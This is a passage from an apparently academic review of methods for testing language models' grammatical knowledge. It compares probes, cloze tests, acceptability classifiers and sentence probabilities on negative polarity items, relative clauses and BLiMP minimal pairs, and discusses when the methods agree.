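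BERT's score of 0.58 on direct questions is no better than that of a classifier that has not learned that questions permit NPIs. The sets for direct questions have only four sentences, and the only bad one is "The guy has worked with any teenagers". A classifier that rejected every sentence with an NPI would wrongly reject the question "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" but get the other three sentences right. Its correlation would be (2 × 1 − 0 × 1) / √(2 × 3 × 1 × 2) = 0.58, though other errors could produce the same figure.

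### Ranking a pair and labelling both sentences

A classifier can rank the sentences of a pair correctly and still label one of them wrongly. The following probabilities of "acceptable" are invented, and the classifier accepts a sentence if the probability is above 0.5:

| Good sentence | Bad sentence | P for the good one | P for the bad one | Ranking | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went … | Those boys say that the doctors ever went … | 0.95 | 0.70 | correct | accepts both |
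| Every actress who was talking about any high schools … | Some actress who was talking about any high schools … | 0.40 | 0.10 | correct | rejects both |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 would correct the labels of the first pair but not the second, and lowering it to 0.2 would do the reverse. As with sentence probability, no single threshold works for both pairs. Labelling is also harder to pass by luck, because the chance rate is 25% instead of 50%.

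BERT ranked the sentences in each pair almost perfectly, whether they differed in the NPI, the licensor or the scope. When it had to label both sentences correctly, it remained almost perfect only on pairs that differed in the NPI, and did worse on pairs that differed in the licensor or the scope. The labels revealed differences between the environments, all of which BERT would seem to have mastered about equally well if judged by ranking alone.

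The bag-of-words classifier was also nearly perfect on pairs that differed in the NPI, even when it had to label both sentences. Rejecting every sentence with an NPI is enough to solve all of these pairs. The classifier did worse than BERT on the other contrasts. In the example set, the two sentences that differ in scope contain the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier cannot distinguish them.

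The further training makes it hard to say what BERT knew beforehand. Warstadt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with training sentences from CoLA, a collection of more than 10,000 examples from the linguistics literature. The resulting classifier did worse on most of the generated environments but better on 104 handwritten sentences from an earlier study, some of which had an NPI after the licensor but outside its scope. BERT probably learned some things from the generated sentences that were specific to their templates.

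### Cloze and probe results for the same features

The cloze test only works for pairs that differ in a single token, so it cannot test scope, where "ever" moves to another position. When BERT chose between an NPI and its replacement, its accuracy was between 76% and 93% in every environment. Its accuracy on licensors varied much more, and was high for conditionals, "not" and "only" but low for superlatives and quantifiers. The low score for quantifiers may be partly due to the test sentences, since people often rejected the good ones too.

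The cloze scores also have an avoidable weakness. "Often" is the right answer in every pair that contrasts it with "ever", so a model that always gave "often" the higher probability would get all of these pairs right. A better test would compare the probability of "ever" in the same position after "whether" and after "that", as Ettinger did with "served" in the role-reversal sentences. The sets of eight already contain the sentences for this comparison.

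Probes on BERT detected licensors almost perfectly, but so did the bag-of-words classifier. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that licensors have similar word vectors because they tend to occur with NPIs, and that BERT may rely on the same similarity. The probes' success is therefore weak evidence that BERT represents the structure of the sentence.

Scope is a better test of structure because it depends at least on word order. BERT did better than the bag-of-words model on this test, but its scores were inconsistent across environments and improved after further training on NPI sentences.

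BERT ranked the scope pairs almost perfectly, while probes for scope gave mixed results. These findings are compatible because the two methods tested different things. The probe had to identify the position of "often" as well as "ever", and relative to "that" as well as "whether". An acceptability classifier can ignore position unless the sentence contains an NPI. The classifier also had an advantage because training could change all of BERT's parameters, whereas the probe had to use the hidden states as they were.

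Warstadt and colleagues conclude that BERT has systematic but uneven knowledge of NPIs, and that this knowledge does not strictly separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences. They advise researchers to use several methods, because any one task may be too easy to reveal differences or too hard to reveal knowledge that the model has.

Later work tested whether models represent what licensors have in common. *BLiMPPI* describes a 2021 study by Jumelet and colleagues in which a probe trained to recognise contexts that permit NPIs also recognised types of context left out of its training. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) combined probes for the general-to-specific inference pattern with the models' predictions of NPIs, and concludes that language models use a general notion of this pattern to predict where NPIs can occur. Combining the two gives stronger evidence than a probe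 that detects licensors, because it connects what the probe finds to what the model predicts.

### Relative clauses: what the probe learned

Mosbach and colleagues recommend "a combination of probing, diagnostic, and cloze tests" and used all three in their study. They tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller variant of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer).

A relative clause adds information about something mentioned earlier, as in "children who eat vegetables". English uses "who" for people and "which" for things, while "that" can refer to either. "A letter who she hands to Kevin" is therefore ungrammatical. The pronoun can be left out if it would be the object of the clause, as in "the dress I bought", but not if it would be the subject.

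For the probing experiment, Mosbach and colleagues took sentences from American fiction and changed some of them, for example by replacing "who" with "which". They created 48,060 sentences, half of them grammatical. The probe was a linear classifier that received the average of the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence. They compared it with a single rule that accepts any sentence containing "who", "which" or "that". The table shows accuracy on the test sentences, using the best layer of each model:

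| Change to the sentence | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | One rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | grammatical | 83.7% | 85.3% | 83.6% | 100% |
| Pronoun removed | nearly always ungrammatical | 96.0% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| "who" to "which" | ungrammatical | 84.9% | 87.3% | 78.8% | 0% |
| "which" to "who" | ungrammatical | 47.9% | 50.0% | 44.2% | 0% |
| "which" to "that" | grammatical | 80.0% | 77.6% | 72.0% | 100% |
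| All sentences | | 84.6% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 73.7% |

The probes beat the rule by about 9 to 12 percentage points overall, but missed at least half of the sentences in which "who" had replaced "which". Mosbach and colleagues trace this to the training data, where "who" was correct in about 15,000 unchanged sentences and wrong in only about 2,500 others. A probe could therefore do well by accepting any sentence with "who". Probes on the initial word vectors of BERT and RoBERTa almost did this, and recognised fewer than 2% of the sentences with a wrong "who".

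This failure barely affects the overall score because only 346 of the 5,340 test sentences had "which" changed to "who". Getting half of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by only about 3 points. The data had equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overall, but not for each pronoun.

Sentences with a missing pronoun, by contrast, are easy to detect because nearly all the other sentences contain a relative pronoun. Probes on BERT's word vectors detected them with 98.3% accuracy, slightly better than probes on its best layer, so this part of the score is not evidence that BERT represents relative clauses.

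A much larger version of ALBERT reached 93.8% overall and 80.6% on the sentences with a wrong "who". But its hidden states have more than five times as many dimensions, which gives the probe more features to use, so the comparison does not isolate the model's linguistic knowledge.

### Thirty-two diagnostic sentences

Next, Mosbach and colleagues tested the trained probes on 32 sentences made by hand from four originals. In three of the originals, the pronoun refers to a noun. The table shows average scores for versions of these three without a comma before the pronoun. The scores are the probes' outputs before conversion to probabilities, so a probe accepts a sentence if its score is above zero.

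| Example | Correct answer | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a debate which was about … | grammatical | 2.74 | 2.35 | −0.79 |
| a debate on one of the most famous television channels which was about … | grammatical | 2.34 | 1.30 | −1.03 |
| a debate which in many regards was … | grammatical | 1.99 | 2.04 | −1.06 |
| a debate who was about … | ungrammatical | −0.47 | −0.40 | −1.46 |
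| a debate by DeGeneres who was about … | ungrammatical | 0.56 | 0.08 | −1.24 |

On average, the probes on BERT and ALBERT accepted all three kinds of good sentence and rejected "a debate who". They misclassified the last example, presumably because "who" would fit the nearby name "DeGeneres".

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa is the strongest of the three models at recognising the wrong pronoun, but RoBERTa's probe rejected all 32 sentences, so it was bound to be right about the 8 bad ones. It was wrong about all 24 good ones, which makes its overall accuracy 25%.

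RoBERTa's probe did better than its labels suggest, though. All three averages for good sentences in the table are higher than both averages for bad ones, so the probe ranked them correctly. Something about the new sentences may have lowered all of their scores, which would change the labels but not the ranking. A different threshold would still not have worked for every sentence, because good sentences with more than four words between noun and pronoun averaged only −1.42.

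Some of the items are also questionable. In the fourth original, "which" refers to a whole clause, as in "I never saw a penny in royalties, which was all right with me". BERT's probe classified such sentences as grammatical with the comma and ungrammatical without it. The answer key marks both versions as grammatical, but English normally requires the comma, so the probe's classification of the version without it may not be an error.

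These results concern the probes, not the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A probe that learned to accept "who" from an unbalanced training set can accept "a debate by DeGeneres who was" even if the model would never produce that phrase. The researchers could have tested the models directly by hiding the pronoun in the same 32 sentences and comparing the models' probabilities for "who" and "which".

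### Restoring the pronoun

The cloze test used other sentences, taken from magazines and academic writing, with 20 to 50 of each type. Mosbach and colleagues hid the pronoun and recorded each model's most probable word. Two linguists then judged whether that word was grammatical, whether it suited a person or thing as required (animacy), and whether the sentence made sense. These are the results for BERT:

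| Original pronoun | Original restored | Grammatical | Animacy correct | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "who" as subject | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "which" as subject | 2% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| "that" as subject | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| "who" as object | 80% | 94% | 87% | 81% |
| "which" as object | 29% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| "that" as object | 89% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

BERT restored "which" in 2% of the subject clauses, but 98% of its answers were grammatical. It usually predicted "that", which is more common in clauses without a comma and fits just as well. For "The action ___ it contemplates is command", all three models predicted "that" where the writer had used "which". Cloze accuracy here mostly measures agreement with the writer's choice between two correct words.

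The separate judgments also distinguish errors of grammar from errors of meaning. In "I saw a whirl ___ I knew was a large bass", BERT predicted "wind", which is grammatical but makes little sense. In "a person ___ she believed was a man named Christopher", ALBERT predicted "whom", which suits a person but is ungrammatical because the pronoun is the subject of "was".

The difference was larger when the researchers hid the noun before the relative clause. For subject clauses with "which", 98% of the nouns ALBERT predicted were grammatical and all had the right animacy, but only 65% were plausible, compared with 90% of BERT's and 92% of RoBERTa's. For instance, in a sentence about the goodness of a family that had offered someone refuge, ALBERT replaced "family" with "darkness".

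The cloze results help explain the probe's trouble with "who". If BERT could not tell that "who" is wrong after "letter", it should often have chosen "who" instead of "which". Yet its answers had the right animacy in 94% of subject clauses and 100% of object clauses. This suggests that the failure came at least partly from the probe's training and not from BERT. The evidence is incomplete because BERT could avoid choosing between "who" and "which" by answering "that".

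Mosbach and colleagues warn that relying on probing results alone can lead researchers to overestimate a model. The results for "who" suggest that it can also lead them to underestimate one. The ranking of the models also depended on the method. RoBERTa had the most accurate probe on the fiction sentences and the least accurate one on the diagnostic sentences. In the cloze test, BERT was best at restoring the original words, but RoBERTa did best in the linguists' judgments.

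### Threshold, training, items and target

When two methods disagree, they may differ in more than how they score the model. In the NPI study, ranking and labelling used the same classifier and pairs, so only the need for a threshold could explain the difference in results. But the cloze test and the classifier also differed in training and in the pairs they covered, and each part of the relative-clause study used different sentences. More recent studies of larger models make it easier to separate the effects of these differences.

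In Wang and colleagues' results for BLiMP's negative polarity items, a probe and sentence probability both did better when sentences were compared only within minimal pairs. With OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the probe scored the good sentence above the bad one in 91% of pairs, and sentence probability did so in 71%. When good and bad sentences from different pairs were compared as well, these figures fell to 79% and 58%. The probe led by about 20 points in both comparisons, but setting its 79% against the 71% for probability within pairs would make the lead look like only 8 points.

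Model size also affects the comparison. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reports that probes that label individual sentences using a fixed threshold are generally less accurate on BLiMP than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. When the probes also ranked the sentences in each pair, their accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of sentence probability to 6.9 points above it. The probes tended to be less accurate than sentence probability in small models and as accurate or more accurate in larger ones.

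Training can give one method an advantage over the others. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* compared sentence probabilities, direct questions and probes on the same minimal pairs, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen families. Probes consistently scored highest and direct questions lowest. On syntax, probes scored 97% and direct questions 56.1%. The paper proposes treating the probe results as a reliable ground truth for the models' competence.

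However, only the probes had trained on labelled examples from the same test sets. The study corrects for this by training the same kind of probe on random vectors, one for each sentence, and adjusting the score:

corrected score = score × (1 + (0.5 − r) / 0.5)

where r is the score with random vectors. If r is 0.5, the score stays the same, and if r is 0.6, it shrinks by a fifth. But random vectors contain no information about the words in a sentence, so this control cannot detect a probe that relies on a telltale word or on some other regularity in the templates. Word vectors or an untrained network would be a stronger control.

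Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training their probes on scrambled sentences from ordinary text. These probes ranked 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs correctly. The 97% covers only syntax and comes from other models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the higher score depends partly on training with similar items.

Further training of the language model also changes the results of some methods more than others. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, instruction-tuned models answered direct questions about grammar considerably better than the original models, but the probe results hardly changed. The tuning seems to have improved the models' ability to answer the questions more than their knowledge of grammar.

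The items can matter even more than the scoring method. Llama-3.1-8B scored the correct sentence higher in 68% of BLiMP's NPI pairs, according to Wang and colleagues, but in 99.1% of the 212 English pairs in *BLiMPPI*. Both studies used sentence probability with a correction for length. The sentences in *BLiMPPI* come from real text and include expressions such as "yet", whereas all of BLiMP's NPI pairs test "ever". The pairs in *BLiMPPI* are also less closely matched. For example, "Have you sent this to congress yet?" is a question, but its ungrammatical counterpart, "You have sent this to congress yet", is a statement.

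Neither score represents the model's knowledge of NPIs in general. The *BLiMPPI* score may also depend on which pairs the researchers kept. Reviewers checked a sample that deliberately included the pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the wrong sentence. They flagged 30% of the English pairs in the sample for lacking the intended contrast, often because the changed sentence had another grammatical reading. The researchers then corrected or removed the flagged pairs.

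Finally, two methods may measure different abilities. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine ways of choosing the better sentence of a pair in English and Chinese. One of the two best methods measured the probability of a sentence inside a template, and the other measured the probability of answering "yes" to a question about the sentence. These two methods did well on different grammatical phenomena, which suggests that they use different parts of a model's knowledge.

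*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* tested an explanation for such a disagreement. The study used 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters and pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. When the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had to choose between the two sentences, it chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than when the sentences' probabilities were compared.

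A possible reason is that models rarely emphasise words without being asked to, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less informative. If so, an even stranger form of emphasis should reduce accuracy more for sentence probability than for a direct choice between two sentences shown to the model. To test this, the study replaced capitals, bold and italics with random strings of symbols around the emphasised word. Accuracy generally fell, and it fell further for sentence probability, even after a correction for differences in the original scores. Direct choice significantly beat probability in twelve cases, up from five.

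## Whether probe scores and test scores agree across models

If probes and minimal pairs both measure how much grammar a model knows, models that do better on one should usually do better on the other. Testing this requires comparing models, because a single model may score highly on both for unrelated reasons. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found almost no relationship between the two kinds of score. Two studies from 2026 used a different kind of probe and reached more positive conclusions.

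### Syntax trees and minimal pairs in 32 models

The 32 open models had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. They included 21 left-to-right models (such as GPT-2 and Llama 3), seven models that use the words on both sides (such as RoBERTa), and four sizes of T5.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to recover syntax trees from the hidden states of nearly 40,000 newspaper sentences. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree. A variant of this probe can only rotate and rescale the hidden states. The head-word probe predicts which word each word is attached to.

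They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. This gave each model a probe score, which is the share of links in the correct trees that the probe found. They also measured each model's BLiMP accuracy, using sentence probability or, where necessary, pseudo-log-likelihood. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the 32 pairs of scores:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a model whose probe found 10 percentage points more of the links scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average. This slope is not statistically significant (p = 0.117). If there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The adjusted R² was 0.049, so probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy after a correction for chance. The rotating variant gave similar results,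 and the slope for the head-word probe was zero.

Some models may have better hidden states than others, which could raise both their probe scores and their test scores. Even a strong relationship between the two would therefore not have shown that syntax trees were responsible. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task that doesn't involve syntax, predicting the distance between two words' vectors in GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, so that information about parts of speech could not help the probe.

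The control probe predicted BLiMP accuracy about as well as the structural probe did, with an adjusted R² of 0.032. When the equation included both, the structural probe's slope fell to 0.109 (p = 0.214). Agarwal and colleagues also trained control probes on the layers where the head-word probe worked best. These explained about 12% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, more than any of the syntax probes did.

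### Pronouns and individual sentences

Syntax probe scores significantly predicted accuracy on only one BLiMP phenomenon, pronoun agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves / herself"), with an adjusted R² of 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for its variant. But the control probe, whose task had nothing to do with verb forms, predicted accuracy on irregular forms ("Aaron broke / broken the unicycle") with an adjusted R² of 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into an isolated correlation. All three syntax probes had slightly negative, nonsignificant slopes for subject-verb agreement and filler-gap sentences, where the syntax tree should matter a great deal.

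They also looked at individual pairs in four difficult groups. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the crucial link is between "prints" and "aggravate", because the verb must agree with "prints", not "vase". For each pair, they recorded whether the structural probe found the crucial link and whether the model scored the acceptable sentence higher. In three of the four groups, the two results disagreed in about 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

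This figure looks no better than chance, but it is hard to interpret. If a model gets 90% of pairs right and the probe finds the link in 50%, the results must disagree in at least 40% of pairs, even if the model is right every time the probe finds the link. If the results are unrelated, they disagree in 50%. A clearer test would compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the other pairs. In this example, those accuracies would be 100% and 80% if the results were as closely related as possible, and 90% on both sets if they were unrelated.

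Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole trees. Within each BLiMP group, they compared each model's average probe score on the pairs it got right with its average on the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 groups had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right. However, sentences in a BLiMP group come from the same template, so their trees may be too similar for this test to detect much.

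### How much the null result rules out

With only 32 models, the slope is uncertain. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.30. At the upper end, a model whose probe found 10 percentage points more of the links would score 3 points higher on BLiMP, on average. A study of 32 independent models would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 40% of the time, and these models are not independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and five versions of Llama. A modest relationship is therefore possible, but a very close one is unlikely, so a tree probe is a poor substitute for testing a model on minimal pairs.

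The range of probe scores may also be too narrow to show a relationship. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that 13 structural probes for recent models found 56% to 67% of the links at their best layers. With a slope of 0.133, an 11-point difference in probe score would correspond to only 1.5 points on BLiMP, which other differences between models could easily hide.

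Models do differ consistently on BLiMP, though, and a good predictor could explain those differences. Graichen and colleagues ranked the models in their review separately for each phenomenon, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between phenomena was about 0.5. If one model did better than another on one phenomenon, it also did better on a second about 75% of the time. However, their collection included some very weak models, which made the differences between models larger.

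The most important objection is that recovering a tree and choosing the better sentence are different skills. To choose "aggravate", a model needs to identify "prints" as the subject, but it also needs to know that "prints" is plural and which verb form goes with a plural. The tree hardly helps a model choose between "broke" and "broken". The probes also analysed only the acceptable sentence in each pair, so their scores don't show how the model represents the error.

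The trees do not always link a subject directly to the verb that agrees with it, either. In the annotation scheme that Agarwal and colleagues used, the subject of "have alarmed" is attached to "alarmed", although "have" agrees with it. They left such pairs out of their analysis of individual links, which reduced the two agreement groups from 1,000 pairs each to 236 and 345. The overall probe scores still include the sentences they left out.

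It is also unclear how much models rely on these trees. Tucker and colleagues' interventions suggest that BERT sometimes uses them. But *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet proved that a model uses the syntactic information structural probes detect. If a model chooses verb forms without using the tree, there is little reason to expect its tree scores to predict its accuracy.

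### A probe trained on scrambled sentences

Wang and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training a probe to detect grammaticality itself. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. For example, deleting two words turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge a sample, and it accepted about 94% of the original sentences and 6% of the damaged ones.

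The probe was a linear classifier that received the hidden state at the last token of a sentence, usually a punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues chose the best layer for each of their six models using held-back sentences of the same kind as its training data. The probe was not trained on BLiMP or the other test sets, whose errors are much subtler than random insertions. For comparison, they also scored sentences by their average log-probability per token.

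To compare the methods on single sentences, they used a measure called AUC, which stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of good sentences a classifier accepts against the share of bad sentences it accepts, as the threshold for acceptance changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half:

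AUC = (combinations where the good sentence scores higher + ½ × ties) / (n₊ × n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad sentences. As in Hu and colleagues' test on pooled sentences, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The measure needs no fixed threshold, and a model gains nothing by always answering "good" on a set such as CoLA, where 70% of sentences are acceptable.

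Suppose there are two minimal pairs. The good and bad sentences score 0.9 and 0.6 in the first pair, and 0.4 and 0.2 in the second. The good sentence scores higher in both pairs, so accuracy within pairs is 100%. AUC compares every good sentence with every bad one, which makes four comparisons. The good sentence scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75.

The table shows the English results. Each range covers the 95% confidence intervals of all six models:

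| Test set | Comparison | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | within pairs, accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP | all sentences, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | all sentences, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | all sentences, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe did better than probability in every model on all three sets. Its lead was larger on BLiMP when the comparisons included sentences from different pairs, because such sentences differ in content as well as grammaticality. Even the best probe ranked about a fifth of these comparisons wrongly.

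The probe did much worse than probability on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, so the probe probably doesn't just detect strange sentences. Some of this gap is expected, however, because the researchers trained the probe to detect damaged sentences, whereas probability depends on how likely an event is.

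The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with the models' probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP. Giving the probe the sentence's log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its results. One explanation is that the hidden states already contain this information. A separate probe could predict the average log-probability from the last hidden state fairly well, with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68.

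The grammaticality probe had an advantage because it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while the probability score had no such training. The probe's lead shows that the hidden states contain information about grammaticality that the probability of a single sentence does not reveal.

### Separating grammaticality from probability and plausibility

Li and Kim used the simpler mass-mean probe on 25 models in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. It succeeded on 13.4% to 94.0% of BLiMP groups, depending on the model. However, a probe could succeed with fairly low accuracy, and successful probes on English averaged about 67% in five of the models with the clearest signals.

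The probes did not depend much on sentence probability, since they stayed accurate when Li and Kim trained them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. When Li and Kim instead used probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, which made probability an especially useful clue, accuracy changed by only −2.6 to +1.5 points.

To test the role of plausibility, Li and Kim used a data set with two versions of each grammatical contrast. In one version, the sentences make sense. In the other, both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences combine a verb with nouns that do not suit its meaning. A probe that detected general oddness would have trouble telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the second version, because all of them are odd. But probes fitted on the sensible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on the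 nonsensical ones, and the largest drop in any model was 4.3 points.

Some overlap remained, since probes fitted on grammatical contrasts sometimes worked on plausibility or truth. To remove it, Li and Kim subtracted from the probe's direction, θ, the part that lies along φ, the direction for the other property. Amnesic probing applies the same subtraction to hidden states. Removing the average direction for properties such as plausibility, truth and how easy a sentence is to picture barely changed the results, and neither did removing only the direction most similar to θ. When φ was instead the average of 26 directions for other grammatical contrasts, the probes could no longer recognise errors. The different contrasts therefore share a direction that is largely separate from the other properties tested. The smallest models were again the most affected.

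The probes also worked across types of error. Li and Kim fitted one probe on each of 40 BLiMP groups and tested every probe on all 40. Leaving out tests where the training and test groups belonged to the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy at the end of the sentence was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the probes picked up some information specific to particular constructions.

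### Which constructions favour which method

Within BLiMP pairs, Li and Kim's probe did worse than sentence probability in small models but matched or beat it in larger ones. The probe's advantage over sentence probability correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters at 0.79.

The model size at which probes start to score higher than probability comparisons depends partly on the probe. Li and Kim used the final layer of every model. Wang and colleagues chose the best layer, usually near the middle, and trained the probe's weights to separate the two classes. Their probe scored higher than probability comparisons even in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

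Li and Kim also found that some BLiMP groups favoured the probe in nearly all models, while others favoured probability. Wang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for whole phenomena. The table gives averages across their six models, calculated from the published figures:

| Phenomenon | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe | AUC, probability | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | 99% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
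| Ellipsis | 85% | 75% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Quantifiers | 70% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Island effects | 69% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 83% | 93% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Argument structure | 70% | 83% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Negative polarity items | 70% | 88% | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Within pairs, probability did better than the probe on pronoun agreement and ellipsis in all six models, while the probe did better on negative polarity items, argument structure and islands. Which method did better on quantifiers varied by model.

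For pronoun agreement, the results depend on whether sentences are compared within a pair or across pairs. "Many girls insulted themselves" almost always gets a higher probability than the same sentence with "herself". But when sentences from different pairs are compared, probability separates good sentences from bad ones poorly, and the probe does much better. The message-and-error model predicts this weakness of probability, because the effect of the message on probability cancels out only when both sentences express the same message.

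The Dutch results follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues applied their English-trained probe to Dutch minimal pairs in four Llama and Gemma models. Within pairs, probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models (84% against 77% in Llama-3.1-8B, for example). For single sentences, the probe had the higher AUC in all four (0.65 against 0.62 in the same model). The probe's training on English may explain some of its weakness on the Dutch pairs, but not all of it, since the same probe was more accurate than probability on Chinese pairs.

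On a Russian set of single sentences, the English-trained probe reached an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65. Probability scored below chance, at 0.44 to 0.47, which means that the models tended to assign higher probability to the unacceptable sentences. This may reflect differences in content rather than the errors themselves, because the sentences were not in matched pairs.

### Success rates in 337 papers

Probing and behavioural results also differ across the wider literature. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate differed little between phenomena, whereas behavioural scores are clearly higher for agreement than for quantifiers or islands. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing is not by itself a reliable measure of how well a model represents syntax or whether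 the model uses it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the mismatch has other possible causes. The review classified each probing study as a success, a failure or a mixed result, based on its reported results. Probes with 70% and 95% accuracy could both count as successes, which would hide differences between phenomena. The behavioural results were accuracy scores, which make such differences easy to see.

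Probing studies also used ordinary text more often, while behavioural studies mostly used controlled sentences. A phenomenon may therefore look easy to probe because ordinary text contains few difficult examples of it. Journals and conferences may also favour positive findings, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge, so the true success rate could be below 85%.

A similar share of the 140 papers on internal mechanisms, 79%, reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. However, 81% of the methods in the review only observe models, and more observational studies would not settle whether models use the information that probes detect.

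### How the results fit together

Agarwal and colleagues' result suggests that probes reveal little about grammatical performance, while the other two studies suggest that they reveal a lot. These results don't necessarily conflict, partly because the probes detect different things. A model could place good and bad sentences in different regions of its hidden states without storing a full syntax tree in a form that a linear probe can read. It could also store the tree and still produce the wrong verb form.

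The studies also make different comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues mainly tested whether models with higher probe scores have higher BLiMP scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether a probe can separate good from bad sentences within each model. A method can work well within every model and still fail to predict which model will do best on another measure. Wang and colleagues' own BLiMP results illustrate this:

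| Model | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79–80% | 80–81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 84–85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77–78% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75% | 86–87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 88% |

The probe is more accurate in every row, but the two columns rank the models in opposite orders. The model with the highest accuracy by probability has the lowest by probe, and the two Gemma models have the lowest by probability and the highest by probe. Six models from three families are too few to show that the two measures generally move in opposite directions. But the table shows that probe accuracy need not predict accuracy based on probability, even when the probe is trained for grammaticality and tested on the same sentences.

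Model size may contribute to this. Li and Kim's probes improved markedly with size, while White and Arase found that newer models of up to 72 billion parameters did no better than GPT-2 on BLiMP when scored by sentence probability. If probe scores keep rising with size after test scores have levelled off, the two will correlate only weakly among larger models, even if both depend on grammatical knowledge.

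Finally, Agarwal and colleagues measured BLiMP accuracy only within pairs, where probability works best and where the probe's advantage in Wang and colleagues' study was smallest. A fairer test of whether the methods agree would use grammaticality probes on many models and compare both methods within pairs and on single sentences. Li and Kim's 25 models would be a good starting point, since they already have both kinds of score for every BLiMP group.

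## What agreement between methods can and cannot establish

Researchers who compare methods usually recommend using several of them. Each method has known weaknesses, but a result seems more trustworthy when methods with different weaknesses agree on it. The argument has five steps:

1. Each method sometimes gives the wrong answer about whether a model knows a rule.
2. The methods go wrong for different reasons.
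3. They are therefore unlikely to give the same wrong answer.
4. For the rule in question, they give the same answer.
5. So that answer is probably right.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the value of agreement depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. Assume that half of all models know a rule, and that each of two methods gives a success for 90% of the models that know it and 20% of those that don't. After one success, the probability that a model knows the rule is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the methods' errors are independent, a second success raises this to 95%. If half of each method's false successes come from a cue that produces them in both methods, the second success raises it only to 88%. If the two methods always give the same result, the probability stays at 82%.

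### How methods come to share errors

Methods that use the same items share any mistakes in the answer key. For example, raters often rejected the quantifier sentences labelled acceptable in Warstadt and colleagues' NPI set. A model that also rejected them would score badly by every method, and the agreement between methods would wrongly suggest that it had not learned the rule.

Templates can cause the same problem. In the pairs that contrast "ever" with "often", a general preference for "often" would raise scores in both the cloze test and the acceptability task. The two results would agree, but neither would be evidence that the model knows which words permit "ever".

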